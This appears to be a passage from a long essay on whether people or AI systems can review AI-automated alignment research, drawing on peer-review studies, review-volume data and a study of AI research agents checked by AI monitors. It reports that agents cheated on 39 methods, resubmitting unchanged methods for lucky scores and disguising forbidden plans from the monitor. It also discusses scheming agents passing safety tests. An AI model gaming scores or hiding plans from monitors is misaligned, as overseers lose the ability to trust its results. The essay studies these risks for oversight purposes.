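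A commenter on the summary of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues compared this with the pricing of structured credit before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had estimated correlations from a period in which house prices only rose, so their models worked until conditions changed. The commenter doubted that combining the evidence better would have helped, because nobody had an incentive to question which evidence went into the models. The comparison supports the paper's warning, but it also suggests that reviewers need to ask what evidence is missing, as well as how to combine the evidence they have.

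Another commenter thought the danger of overconfidence had been exaggerated. People usually give less weight to work from a source they trust less, so a lab might have millions of AI-written papers that look as good as human ones and learn only as much from them as from thousands of human papers. On this view, the harm is mostly lost productivity, and people's beliefs change fairly little.

Discounting each doubtful paper separately, as sensible readers do, isn't enough. In the invented example, a cautious reviewer might assume that a scheming agent has a two-thirds chance of passing each study, rather than one half. After ten reassuring results, the reviewer would still put the chance of scheming at 1.7%, well below the correct 9%, and more papers would push the estimate towards zero. The reviewer has to limit how far all the papers together can lower the estimate while the theory they share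 remains in doubt.

One participant in the discussion had tried building an interface that would show the assumptions and datasets that several studies share. If a dataset turned out to be faulty, a reviewer could see at once which results depended on it. The participant hadn't yet found a version more useful than their ordinary way of working.

Bowkis and colleagues also consider giving reviewers less to combine. An agent could select the most important papers, but the assessment would then depend on that agent's judgement of importance. Alternatively, an agent could produce a few new pieces of research that condense the whole collection's findings. Researchers would score these by how well a second agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. However, if the original papers all made the same mistake, an accurate condensation would preserve it.

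The paper suggests borrowing tools that other fields use to combine related judgements, such as Bayesian belief networks. These diagrams record how pieces of evidence depend on each other and attach probabilities to the connections. They would make a reviewer's assumptions easier to inspect, though the reviewer could include only connections somebody had thought of.

### Why later correction may come too late

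Science has often recovered from bad collective judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. The paper uses this case to show that a field can be wrong for a long time and still make progress if researchers can keep testing and revising their ideas, though this works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

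An overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone found the mistake. Physicists' belief in the aether, by contrast, put nobody in danger while they waited for a better experiment. Charlie Griffin describes a similar problem in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note he wrote for colleagues on the AI Security Institute's alignment team. He thinks alignment research may have too few tasks where people can safely try something, observe the outcome and adjust, which could make it harder to automate than capabilities research.

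The strength of this argument depends on how early mistakes become visible. Researchers can test alignment methods on weaker models, where the risk is low. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. Researchers can therefore find and correct mistakes in much of today's alignment research, as Carlsmith expects of work that resembles normal science. If developers increase capabilities in small steps, a flawed method might also cause visible but survivable problems before it causes a disaster.

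One reply is that methods that work on weaker models may fail beyond human level, where models can be misaligned in more ways and their work is harder to evaluate. Nobody can yet test this directly on models far beyond human level. The disagreement is largely about how much warning people would get.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith gives two reasons to be cautious about hoping that other sciences will solve the evaluation problem first. Evaluation mistakes may have less serious consequences in those sciences, and automation across them may come too late, when much of the time for alignment research has passed and the risk of scheming is higher.

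### Training agents on work that people can grade

If neither review nor later correction is reliable enough, agents have to do the hard-to-supervise work well the first time. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, Joshua Clymer (2025) argues that agents may generalise from work people can grade to work people can't. Employers rely on similar generalisation when they trust someone who has worked carefully under supervision to continue without it.

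Bowkis and colleagues take this possibility seriously. In one of their examples, developers train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. They hope it will also become good at designing experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, because both tasks require understanding why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the agent may only learn to predict their results. The developers also can't measure whether the skill has carried over unless they can judge the new experiments, and judging them was the original problem.

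The authors don't think models' ability to write well is much evidence of this kind of generalisation. Writing is a fuzzy task, since it is hard to say exactly what makes writing good, but it is easy to supervise because people recognise good writing reliably enough to train a model on their judgements.

These objections show that successful generalisation would be hard to confirm, not that it won't happen. The authors suggest trying different kinds of training and testing the agents on research problems that people solved after the models' training data ended. Good results would support Clymer's view, but only for problems that people have been able to solve.

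The other approach is scalable oversight, a family of methods for helping people supervise work they couldn't judge well unaided, often by splitting it into easier questions. The authors argue that some of these questions will still need difficult judgements, and that existing methods can't satisfactorily recombine answers that are uncertain and related. For example, asking a separate question about each of the ten papers wouldn't reveal the theory they share.

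A commenter on the LessWrong summary objected that the paper criticises a rather naive plan. The commenter thought many people hope that AI systems will build a theory of alignment from the ground up, rather than run safety tests on the next model. A good theory might reduce the need to combine hundreds of related experiments. But people would still have to decide whether the theory was right, and a theory full of new concepts might be especially hard to judge.

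In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Automation collapse*, one participant suggested looking for ways to automate less. If a lab had a convincing argument that people would recognise correct safety work by AI, the same argument might support a more constrained setup that is easier to analyse and in which people define more of the structure. The participant added that nobody yet has a well-developed argument of that kind.

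## The view that AI should do most of the reviewing

The opposite response is to have AI systems do most of the reviewing as well as the research, with people stepping in only at chosen points. One reason is that AI systems are much cheaper than people. In the August study, Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an AAR at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. Those figures are for doing research, but the same models should cost about as much per hour to review it.

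Another reason is speed. Cornel Nesseler, a journal editor, complains in *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research* that authors can wait half a year for reports their own AI could have written in less than a minute. The delay would matter even more in a lab that runs many AI agents. At one cardiology journal, the median human review took 17 days. At that pace, a review of one of the August study's 48-hour runs would arrive more than two weeks after the run ended.

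AI reviewers can also run the code and look up the references, which human reviewers often skip when short of time. Even an AI reviewer somewhat worse than a person might find more errors overall if most papers would otherwise go unread. AI reviewing already happens, openly or not. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) cites an estimate that 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. It proposes making the practice open and putting it under human supervision.

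### AI reviews against well-paid experts

King and Worthington (2026), of Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, make the boldest claim about quality. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, they say that AI reviews are now "better, by every measure we could construct" than those of well-paid human experts.

Their sample was 124 papers that academics had submitted since 2019 to rapidPeer, a service that gives university researchers double-blind reviews before they approach a journal. Experts in the field choose the reviewers, who are paid well and can expect more work if they do a good job. Ten of the papers received two reviews, making 134 in total. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. These reviewers should be harder to beat than the average volunteer at a journal.

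Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the first, it had only the anonymised manuscript and the human reviewers' instructions. In the second, it had a purpose-built prompt and searched the web about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5, from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews on a list of topics it had fixed in advance for each paper. Former editors of major journals also judged a sample of pairs without knowing which review was the AI's. Because AI models can prefer AI-written prose, King and Worthington tested the effect of rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. They also checked the claims in each review against the manuscript.

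The AI reviews beat the human reviews by wide margins on every criterion. They cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often.

This is good evidence that an author who wants help with a draft should ask for an AI review, but weaker evidence that AI reviewers catch the errors that matter. The rapidPeer service asks its reviewers to be constructive and comprehensive, and not to dwell on whether a paper meets a particular standard. King and Worthington contrast this with journal reviewers who look for a fatal flaw early in a paper so that they can stop reading. But reviewers of safety research need to find fatal flaws. A judge who compares two reviews also can't easily notice an error that both missed. King and Worthington say that they did not measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers, or what would happen to research as a whole if journals switched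 to AI.

### Comparisons that point in opposite directions

King and Worthington cite two recent studies with conflicting results. In one, which covered 119 articles in the medical journal BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied substantive points than ChatGPT did. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok concluded from this study that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgement.

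Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, took 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, which had accepted half of them and rejected the rest. They produced AI reviews with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, then rewrote all 118 human and AI reviews in one format to disguise their origin. Two editors scored the reviews on seven qualities, including precision, balance and politeness. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and the human ones 11.4. The AI advantage was significant on five qualities according to the text, but on six according to the results table, which adds how well the reviewer understood the manuscript.

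However, the AI's recommendations were no better than the humans'. The AI matched the journal's decision on 27 of the 40 papers (67.5%), while the majority of human reviewers matched it on 23 of the 32 papers where they didn't tie (71.9%). Guessing would have scored about 50%. The human figure is probably slightly inflated, because the editors presumably read those reviews before deciding. The AI recommended rejecting only 12 of the 20 papers the journal rejected, and the humans only 9 of 16. The journal's decision is also a weak standard, since all 40 papers were eventually published, including the ones it rejected.

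The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because one examined the substance of reviewers' points and the other mostly examined the quality of the reviews as documents. A review can be clear, balanced and polite without identifying the main problem.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) got closer to that question in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* by grading each criticism separately. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They assessed whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct less often (86.2% against 92.3%), but its correct ones tended to matter more.

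Those percentages leave out a large difference in quantity. The researchers limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper and set no limit for the humans. Across all the ratings, 544 criticisms from the best-rated humans passed every test, against 259 from GPT-5.2. Kim and colleagues regard the cap as a stricter bar for the AI, but it could also help the AI by keeping weaker criticisms off its list. An author in a hurry might well prefer the shorter list, but someone checking a safety claim would want the other valid criticisms too, and we can't tell from the study how good GPT-5.2's next five would have been.

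### One AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The largest trial so far took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. The organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). Generating the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated computing credits. Each paper also had at least two human reviewers. The AI review contained no score or recommendation, and people made all the decisions.

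The system first made separate passes over the paper to look for problems in its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, with tools for running code and searching the literature. The model then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

The organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was 0.67 points on a five-point scale, for identifying technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to overemphasise minor issues. In written comments, the most common complaint about the pilot was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance. The AI reviews were useful to 53.9% of respondents and not useful to 20.2%.

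The survey was voluntary, so people with strong feelings may be over-represented. Authors supplied about 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, and they favoured the AI more strongly than committee members did. Some authors were rating a human reviewer who had just given their paper a low score, whereas the AI gave no scores. This could explain part of the AI's lead.

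Committee members' answers are more informative about whether AI could replace them. Among them, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 flaws that a language model had planted in published papers. The full system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It did best on correctness (76%) and worst on significance (45%), which fits the complaints in the survey. These figures are only a rough guide to performance on real papers, because artificial flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones, and another model decided whether each review had found the flaw.

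### Opus 4.8 checks Opus 4.8

The August study applied automated review to alignment research itself. Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents and the monitors that checked their work.

Before an experiment could run, one monitor checked the code. It approved a method only if the training data did not come from the agent or another frontier model, the method used no benchmark data, and no larger model had generated examples for it. Another monitor compared the code with the agent's mini-paper. It rejected the method if the two differed materially or the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work. Approval applied only to that exact code, so an agent that changed anything had to apply again.

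After each run, another monitor scanned the full record of every agent's actions and written reasoning. Opus 4.8 then reread each suspicious record in full and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). Chen and colleagues reported none of the 39 as results, and only one reached the top three on its leaderboard.

Reading 1,601 records closely would have been tedious and expensive for people, so this is an achievement for automated review. But the 39 cases are only those the monitor found, and the true number could be higher. At least one of them had passed the checks before training, since the system scored only approved code. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might do more damage.

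The monitors also had a fairly narrow job, which was to check whether the agents had followed rules that people had written. That task is much more clearly defined than judging whether a benchmark measures honesty or whether a result will hold for a more capable model.

### The same model may make the same mistake twice

The main objection to this arrangement is that a reviewer from the same model family as the author may share the author's errors. If Opus 4.8 designs an experiment around a false assumption, another copy of Opus 4.8 may make the same assumption, so its approval would not count as independent review.

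It is easy to underestimate how much review suffers when reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose that two reviewers each catch 64% of the errors in a paper. If their misses are independent, only about 13% of the errors get past both (0.36²). If they miss exactly the same errors, 36% get past both, the same as with one reviewer.

How well a model can review its own work depends on the kind of error. When a mini-paper doesn't match its code, a fresh copy of the same model can often catch the mismatch. The copy is less likely to catch an error that comes from a mistaken belief the model acquired in training, because it has the same belief.

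One possible remedy is to use a reviewer from another model family. King and Worthington did something similar when they had GPT-5.5 judge Claude's reviews, so that the two models would "share no lineage". But Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers built on models from different companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) still made similar criticisms more often than human reviewers did. They compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers, and counted a pair as similar if the reviewers made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. About 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers were similar, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two humans.

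Some of that overlap may be harmless. All three models had the same instructions and could make only five points, so they may have agreed on the most important problems. Their shared gaps are more worrying. All three missed the same 41% (about) of the human criticisms that the scientists had judged correct, important and well supported.

None of these comparisons tested AI reviewers on research that AI agents had designed and carried out, where shared errors would do the most harm. King and Worthington's papers came from university faculty, and human researchers also wrote the *Nature* and cardiology papers. An AI reviewer might do worse on a paper written by the same model than these results suggest, but how much worse is unknown.

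### Lenient and easily fooled reviewers

AI reviewers can also be too generous. For *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) asked six OpenAI models to review 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four accepted nearly all of the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference itself had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions, but that comparison is fair only if the 137 papers were typical submissions. Verma also gave the models no target acceptance rate, and all six are well behind today's best. Still, AAAI-26 used GPT-5, and these results suggest that its organisers were sensible not to ask the model for scores.

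Others report that AI reviewers can be deliberately manipulated. King and Worthington list this among the known worries about AI review, and in July 2026 *Science News* ran an article by Ananya, *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. This weakness is worse in an automated reviewer than in a person, because a lab would use the same reviewer thousands of times, and a trick that fools a widely used model may keep working until somebody notices.

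Authors can cause a similar problem without intending to deceive. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, argues that even purely advisory checks change what researchers do. If a tool rewards visible signs of rigour, authors will supply more of them and may spend less time on theory or exploratory work, which it does not reward.

A small experiment in the August study illustrates the risk. Chen and colleagues ran extra agents that could pursue a method only if an AI judge rated it novel enough. The winning methods' novelty ratings rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking (taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage). In the separate behavioural audits, however, only the new power-seeking method generalised better, by a wide margin, while the new sycophancy method did worse. There was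 only one run for each failure, so this difference could be chance.

### What advocates would leave to people

Hardly anyone who has tested AI reviewers proposes removing people. King and Worthington go furthest, but they present the switch as a policy choice with "concerning downsides". Zancanaro and colleagues suggest using AI to sort incoming papers, give second opinions and guarantee a minimum standard, and they say they don't advocate replacing human reviewers. Kim and colleagues' results support mixed panels more than fully automated ones. They found that replacing one human reviewer with an AI reviewer barely reduced the variety of criticism, but replacing the whole panel would lose about half of the human reviewers' specific points.

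For alignment research, Chen and colleagues describe a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. People would also have to notice failures that no benchmark covers yet, because the agents would have nothing to optimise. If AI did most of the reviewing, the overall safety assessment would be another natural decision to leave to people. The AAAI-26 organisers similarly let the AI criticise papers but left acceptance to the committee.

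This is a reasonable way to use scarce human attention, provided that the AI reviewers pass on what the people need to know. At AAAI-26, the AI system sometimes found flaws and then left them out of the review. The stage that looked specifically for problems of significance caught 53% of the planted flaws of that kind, but the finished reviews mentioned only 45%. The organisers had saved the output of every stage, so a person could have found the omitted flaws, but a committee member who read only the finished review would have had no reason to look.

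## Whether reviewers can keep pace with the volume

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents in the August study produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. The main obstacle is a shortage of people who can read a method and work out whether it does what its author claims. Computing time is less of a problem. At half an hour each, training all 1,601 methods again would take about 800 hours on one processor, and the agents had already done it once.

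### A paper written before the result

The researchers used mini-papers to make the methods readable. In each one, the agent explains why the failure arises and why its method should help, cites at least five related works, and gives the training objective as an equation. It then describes the data and training settings, and declares whether it used any outside models or benchmark data. The abstract has to be neutral, "with no selling and no claimed outcome". The system freezes the text before training starts and later posts it next to the score.

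In one example, the agent proposes reducing sycophancy by training on conversations in which the user challenges the model's first answer. The model writes two continuations, one that keeps its first answer and one that gives in, and the training makes the first more likely relative to the second. The agent argues that this should work better than copying good transcripts, because copying doesn't discourage the model from giving in. Someone who knows the field could read the proposal in perhaps 15 minutes and start asking useful questions. For instance, since the user's challenge always follows a fixed template, they could ask whether the model might learn to resist that wording and still give in to other kinds of pressure.

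Freezing the text works like preregistration in medicine and psychology, where researchers publish their plan before they collect the data. An agent can't see a good score and then invent a reason for it. But preregistration is most convincing when there is one plan and one result. The agents made roughly 150 attempts on each failure, so a method could score highest partly by luck, and its mini-paper would then look like a successful prediction.

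The cheating cases show the same limit. In 26 of the 39 cases the monitor confirmed, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The description of such a method can be accurate, so a reviewer who reads it might not notice the cheating. In eight cases the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer, and a person who read only the mini-papers could be misled too.

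The later methods are also harder to read. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the complexity of every mini-paper, and complexity rose during the run for all ten failures. The methods' scores rose too, so the methods a reviewer most wants to understand tend to be the complicated ones.

### The cost of reading everything

If a proper review of one method took eight hours, including checking the code and rerunning it, reviewing all 1,601 methods would take 12,808 hours, or about seven years of one person's work. At the $150 an hour that the August study paid its human researchers, this would cost about $1.9 million. The eight-hour figure is only an illustration, because the study did not measure how long a review takes.

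The total depends heavily on how thorough the review is. The table assumes a working year of 1,800 hours.

| Time per method | Total hours | One person's working time | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 400 | about 3 months | $60,000 |
| 1 hour | 1,601 | about 11 months | $240,000 |
| 8 hours | 12,808 | about 7 years | $1.9 million |

Producing a method costs much less than reviewing it. Five agents working for the full 48 hours use 240 agent-hours, or about 1.6 hours for each of 150 methods. At $4 per agent-hour, each method costs around $6, not counting the processors. An eight-hour review costs $1,200, nearly 200 times as much.

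A large AI company could afford $1.9 million, but it might struggle to find enough reviewers. If each person reviews one method a day, keeping up with 150 methods in two days takes 75 people, and that covers only a single failure. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers for their whole human comparison.

Most of the methods would probably take less than eight hours each to review, because many are variations on one idea. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on non-sycophantic answers that it had generated itself. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. A reviewer could learn the common method once and then look only at what each agent changed. This would save a lot of time, but small changes can matter. Some agents cheated in how they built their training data, which a reviewer might skim after seeing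 the same basic method 50 times.

### What a random sample can find

A lab that can't review everything could review a random sample. Suppose that 2.4% of the methods have a serious flaw, and that a reviewer who looks at a flawed method has a 50% chance of noticing. (The 2.4% is the rate of confirmed cheating in the August study, borrowed here because nobody has measured the rate of serious errors. The 50% is invented.) Each review then has a 1.2% chance of exposing a flaw, and the chance that 50 reviews expose at least one is:

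$$1 - (1 - 0.024 \times 0.5)^{50} \approx 0.45$$

The reviewers would probably find none of the flaws. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one, they would need to do 191 reviews, which would take about 1,500 hours at eight hours per review.

Fifty reviews would expose an average of 0.6 of the roughly 39 flawed methods, or under 2%. A lab that removed every flawed method its reviewers found would therefore still have nearly all of the flawed methods it started with.

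A sample is more useful for estimating how common flaws are, but 50 reviews don't give a precise estimate. If all 50 found no flaws, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12% (the 95% upper confidence limit), or about 190 flawed methods. That calculation relies on the assumed 50% catch rate. If reviewers noticed only a quarter of the flaws, the same result would be compatible with a rate of over 20%, and no number of reviews would reveal a kind of flaw that reviewers never notice.

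Random checks work better when the problem is widespread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes using them to check whether the people in charge of AI-written research understand it. Auditors would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without help from an AI. If they couldn't, the lab would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could.

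If a quarter of a lab's projects would fail such an audit, nine random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 45 audits. Those figures assume that an auditor always recognises a failure. If an auditor has only a 50% chance of recognising one, the 45 audits become 91.

The audits would cover more work than a review of individual methods, because one audited project can include hundreds of agent runs. A single meeting could therefore cover all 150 methods for one failure, although the auditors could ask about only a few. The team would get little notice and wouldn't know which methods the auditors would choose, which gives it a reason to understand the whole project. But someone can understand an experiment thoroughly and still be wrong about what it means. Bodkin and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has tried the scheme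 and that the grading criteria are immature.

### What happened in software

Programmers faced this problem earlier, and their records show how people respond to it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before the company accepts it.

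By April 2026, the developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. There were only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share approved without comment stayed at about half. Automated review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

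The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. With more reviewers, the total number of pull requests that received comments rose by roughly two-thirds, judging from these percentages, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company accepted roughly the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. This is some evidence that much of the old human review was unnecessary, at least for ordinary software. But both measures are coarse. The acceptance rate is less informative if reviewers become more lenient, and neither measure detects a fault that nobody has noticed yet. Software companies also have customers who complain when something breaks, while safety researchers may not get that warning.

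The company is a single case and was unusually keen on AI, but reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

Bodkin and colleagues examined open-source projects from AI developers, which are closer to alignment research. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024. Humans consistently reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use. But the number of human comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, both for these pull requests and for those with signs of AI use. This doesn't prove that reviewers paid less attention, because they may have been using AI tools to understand the code, which wouldn't show up as comments. Still,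 a lab could report a steady review rate while its reviewers looked at each line less closely.

Anthropic has predicted that if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that the volume of AI-produced work could overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts can't understand.

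### Journals, preprints and proofs

Academic editors have faced a smaller increase. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, analysed 6,957 submissions to the journal *Organization Science*, which they help to edit. Submissions rose 42% between 2022–23 and 2024–25, and papers with substantial AI-generated text accounted for nearly all of the growth. The editors rejected most of these papers, many of them at the first screening. Gartenberg and colleagues say that human effort has protected the review process so far, but that the people doing the work are getting tired.

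Other journals seem to be relying more on that first screening too. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) reports that rejections without outside review grew 72% between 2022 and 2025, while total decisions on submissions grew 43%.

Quick rejection is a sensible defence against poor papers, but it would help less with the output of alignment agents. The AI-assisted submissions to *Organization Science* were often harder to read than human ones, which gave the editors an early clue. The August agents all used the same template, and a monitor had already rejected the mini-papers that left out important details, so an editor skimming the rest would have found few obvious failures to remove.

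Another defence is to limit what people can submit. Submissions to arXiv, where researchers in mathematics, physics and computing post papers before peer review, passed 30,000 for the first time in March 2026. That was more than double the 2020 level, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. Volunteers screen the submissions, and The Next Web notes that the system was never designed to handle machine-generated text at scale. arXiv first introduced a one-year ban for authors who post AI-generated text they evidently haven't checked. *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* (Jones, 2026) reports that arXiv has since decided to cap how many papers an individual can submit.

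A lab could cap its agents' submissions in the same way, perhaps by letting each agent send only its two best methods to a human reviewer. The cap would make the workload manageable, but the agents would then choose which methods the reviewers saw.

Mathematics has a better way to handle volume, at least for some work, because programs can check proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, some of which had machine-checked proofs. If a program has checked a proof, a mathematician mainly has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. Otherwise, somebody has to follow the argument itself to check it.

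### Reviewing only what a decision relies on

Only methods that someone will use need a full eight-hour review. Chen and colleagues reported one winning method for each of the ten failures, and fully reviewing all ten methods would take 80 hours and cost $12,000. Reviewing the top three methods for each failure would still take only 240 hours. Limiting review in this way would mostly solve the volume problem, provided the other methods can safely go unread.

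This is a strong reply when a lab wants to adopt a particular method, because it can test that method again on fresh data. The reviewer would still need some information about the other attempts, because a high score means less if 20 nearly identical methods scored badly.

Review is harder to limit when the decision is an overall safety assessment, which may rely on hundreds of results. Someone has to choose which ones matter, and a lab may be tempted to leave that choice to an AI agent. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of developers said they already used AI to decide which code changes deserved their attention, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests.

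An invented example shows the appeal and the risk of automated screening. Suppose a screen flags 100 of the 1,601 methods as suspicious, and these include 20 of the 39 flawed ones. If people review 50 of the 100 and notice half of the flaws they encounter, they should find about five, roughly eight times the 0.6 they would find in a random sample of 50. But the other 19 flawed methods are among the 1,501 that nobody will read, and they may be the ones that both the screen and the reviewers find hardest to recognise.

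A lab could guard against this by reviewing a random sample of the rejected methods. Bodkin and colleagues propose something similar for their audits, in which auditors could choose most projects by risk but couldn't skip a randomly selected portion. With ten winners and 50 random methods, the full review would take 480 hours, or about three months for one person. Reviewing the random sample still wouldn't find most of the flaws, but it could show that the screen was missing a common problem. It might also turn up unfavourable results that the agent preparing the safety assessment had left out.

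### Condensing the research

Bowkis and colleagues propose another way to give people less to read, which they call "compactification". One agent would condense a body of research into a few new studies, which would be scored by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them. Developers could train agents to improve that score, and people would check the condensed version.

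A reviewer might be able to test the condensed version, because it is new research and not only a summary. In the August study, for example, about 74% of the methods used training data that the target model had generated, and a side experiment suggested that the choice of training objective mattered more than the choice of data. An agent might condense hundreds of these methods into one experiment that compared a few objectives on the same data. A person could repeat that experiment in a day or so and, if the result held up, understand a good deal about why some methods had done better than others.

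But a condensed version can predict results well and still explain them badly. In the August runs, more complex methods tended to score higher, mainly because agents produced both the complex methods and the high scores late in the run. When Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage, the relationship weakened or reversed. A condensed paper claiming that complexity makes a method more effective would help an agent predict many of the scores but mislead a human reader.

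The scoring could also encourage an agent to leave out rare results. If the condensed version described every method as honest, it would miss all 39 cases of cheating but still be right about more than 97% of the methods. For a safety decision, those 39 may matter more than the rest. Researchers could give unusual results extra weight in the score, but they would have to know which ones were important.

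Text that helps one agent predict another's conclusions may not be clear to a person, so researchers would probably want people to attempt some of the predictions too. Bowkis and colleagues present the idea as a direction for future work and have not tested it. Researchers could test it by condensing a set of older papers that share a mistake the field has since discovered, then comparing how often people find the mistake when they read the condensed version and when they read the originals.

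## How often reviewers catch serious errors

A lab with enough reviewers to read everything would still need to know how many serious errors they miss. Medical journals have measured this by planting errors in a paper, sending it to their usual reviewers and counting how many the reviews mention. This gives a catch rate, the share of serious errors that a reviewer finds.

### Planted errors in medical papers

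In 1998, William Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a made-up paper about a migraine treatment, with 10 major errors. The 203 people who reviewed it missed about two-thirds of the errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. Fiona Godlee and colleagues published a similar experiment the same year, in which reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* received a paper with eight planted errors. Many found none, others found one or two, and only a few found four or five.

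Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 *BMJ* reviewers on three papers, each with nine major and five minor mistakes in its methods. The reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors in the first, second and third papers, or 29% to 33%. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper found this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it.

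The experiment also tested whether training helps reviewers. Some attended a workshop, others used a self-taught package, and a control group did neither. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, reported that both trained groups found more major errors than the control group on the next paper, but that the advantage had gone six months later. With or without training, reviewers spent a little under two hours on each review. A later evidence review by Cochrane, which pools the results of medical studies, concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

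Choosing reviewers carefully may help more than giving them a short course. At *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, reviewers whom editors had rated highly reported about twice as many flaws in a fictitious paper as those with low ratings. An AI lab could keep similar records on its reviewers, but it would first need papers with known errors.

Reviewers also miss many problems in real papers. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* (2015) cites a study of published randomised trials, which found that reviewers had identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies. These were gaps in reporting, so some were probably less serious than the *BMJ*'s planted errors.

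### What a catch rate of 30% means

Reviewers can correctly reject a bad paper without finding most of its errors. In the *BMJ* trial, 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejection, as did 84% and 92% of the two trained groups. A reviewer needs to find just one of a paper's nine major errors to have a reason to reject it, but may well miss the single serious error in an otherwise careful paper.

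Suppose that 30% of a lab's papers contain one serious error, that a reviewer catches 30% of such errors, and that the reviewer never reports an error that isn't there. (The first and last of these figures are invented.) If the reviewer finds nothing wrong with a paper, the chance that it still contains a serious error is:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7} \approx 0.23$$

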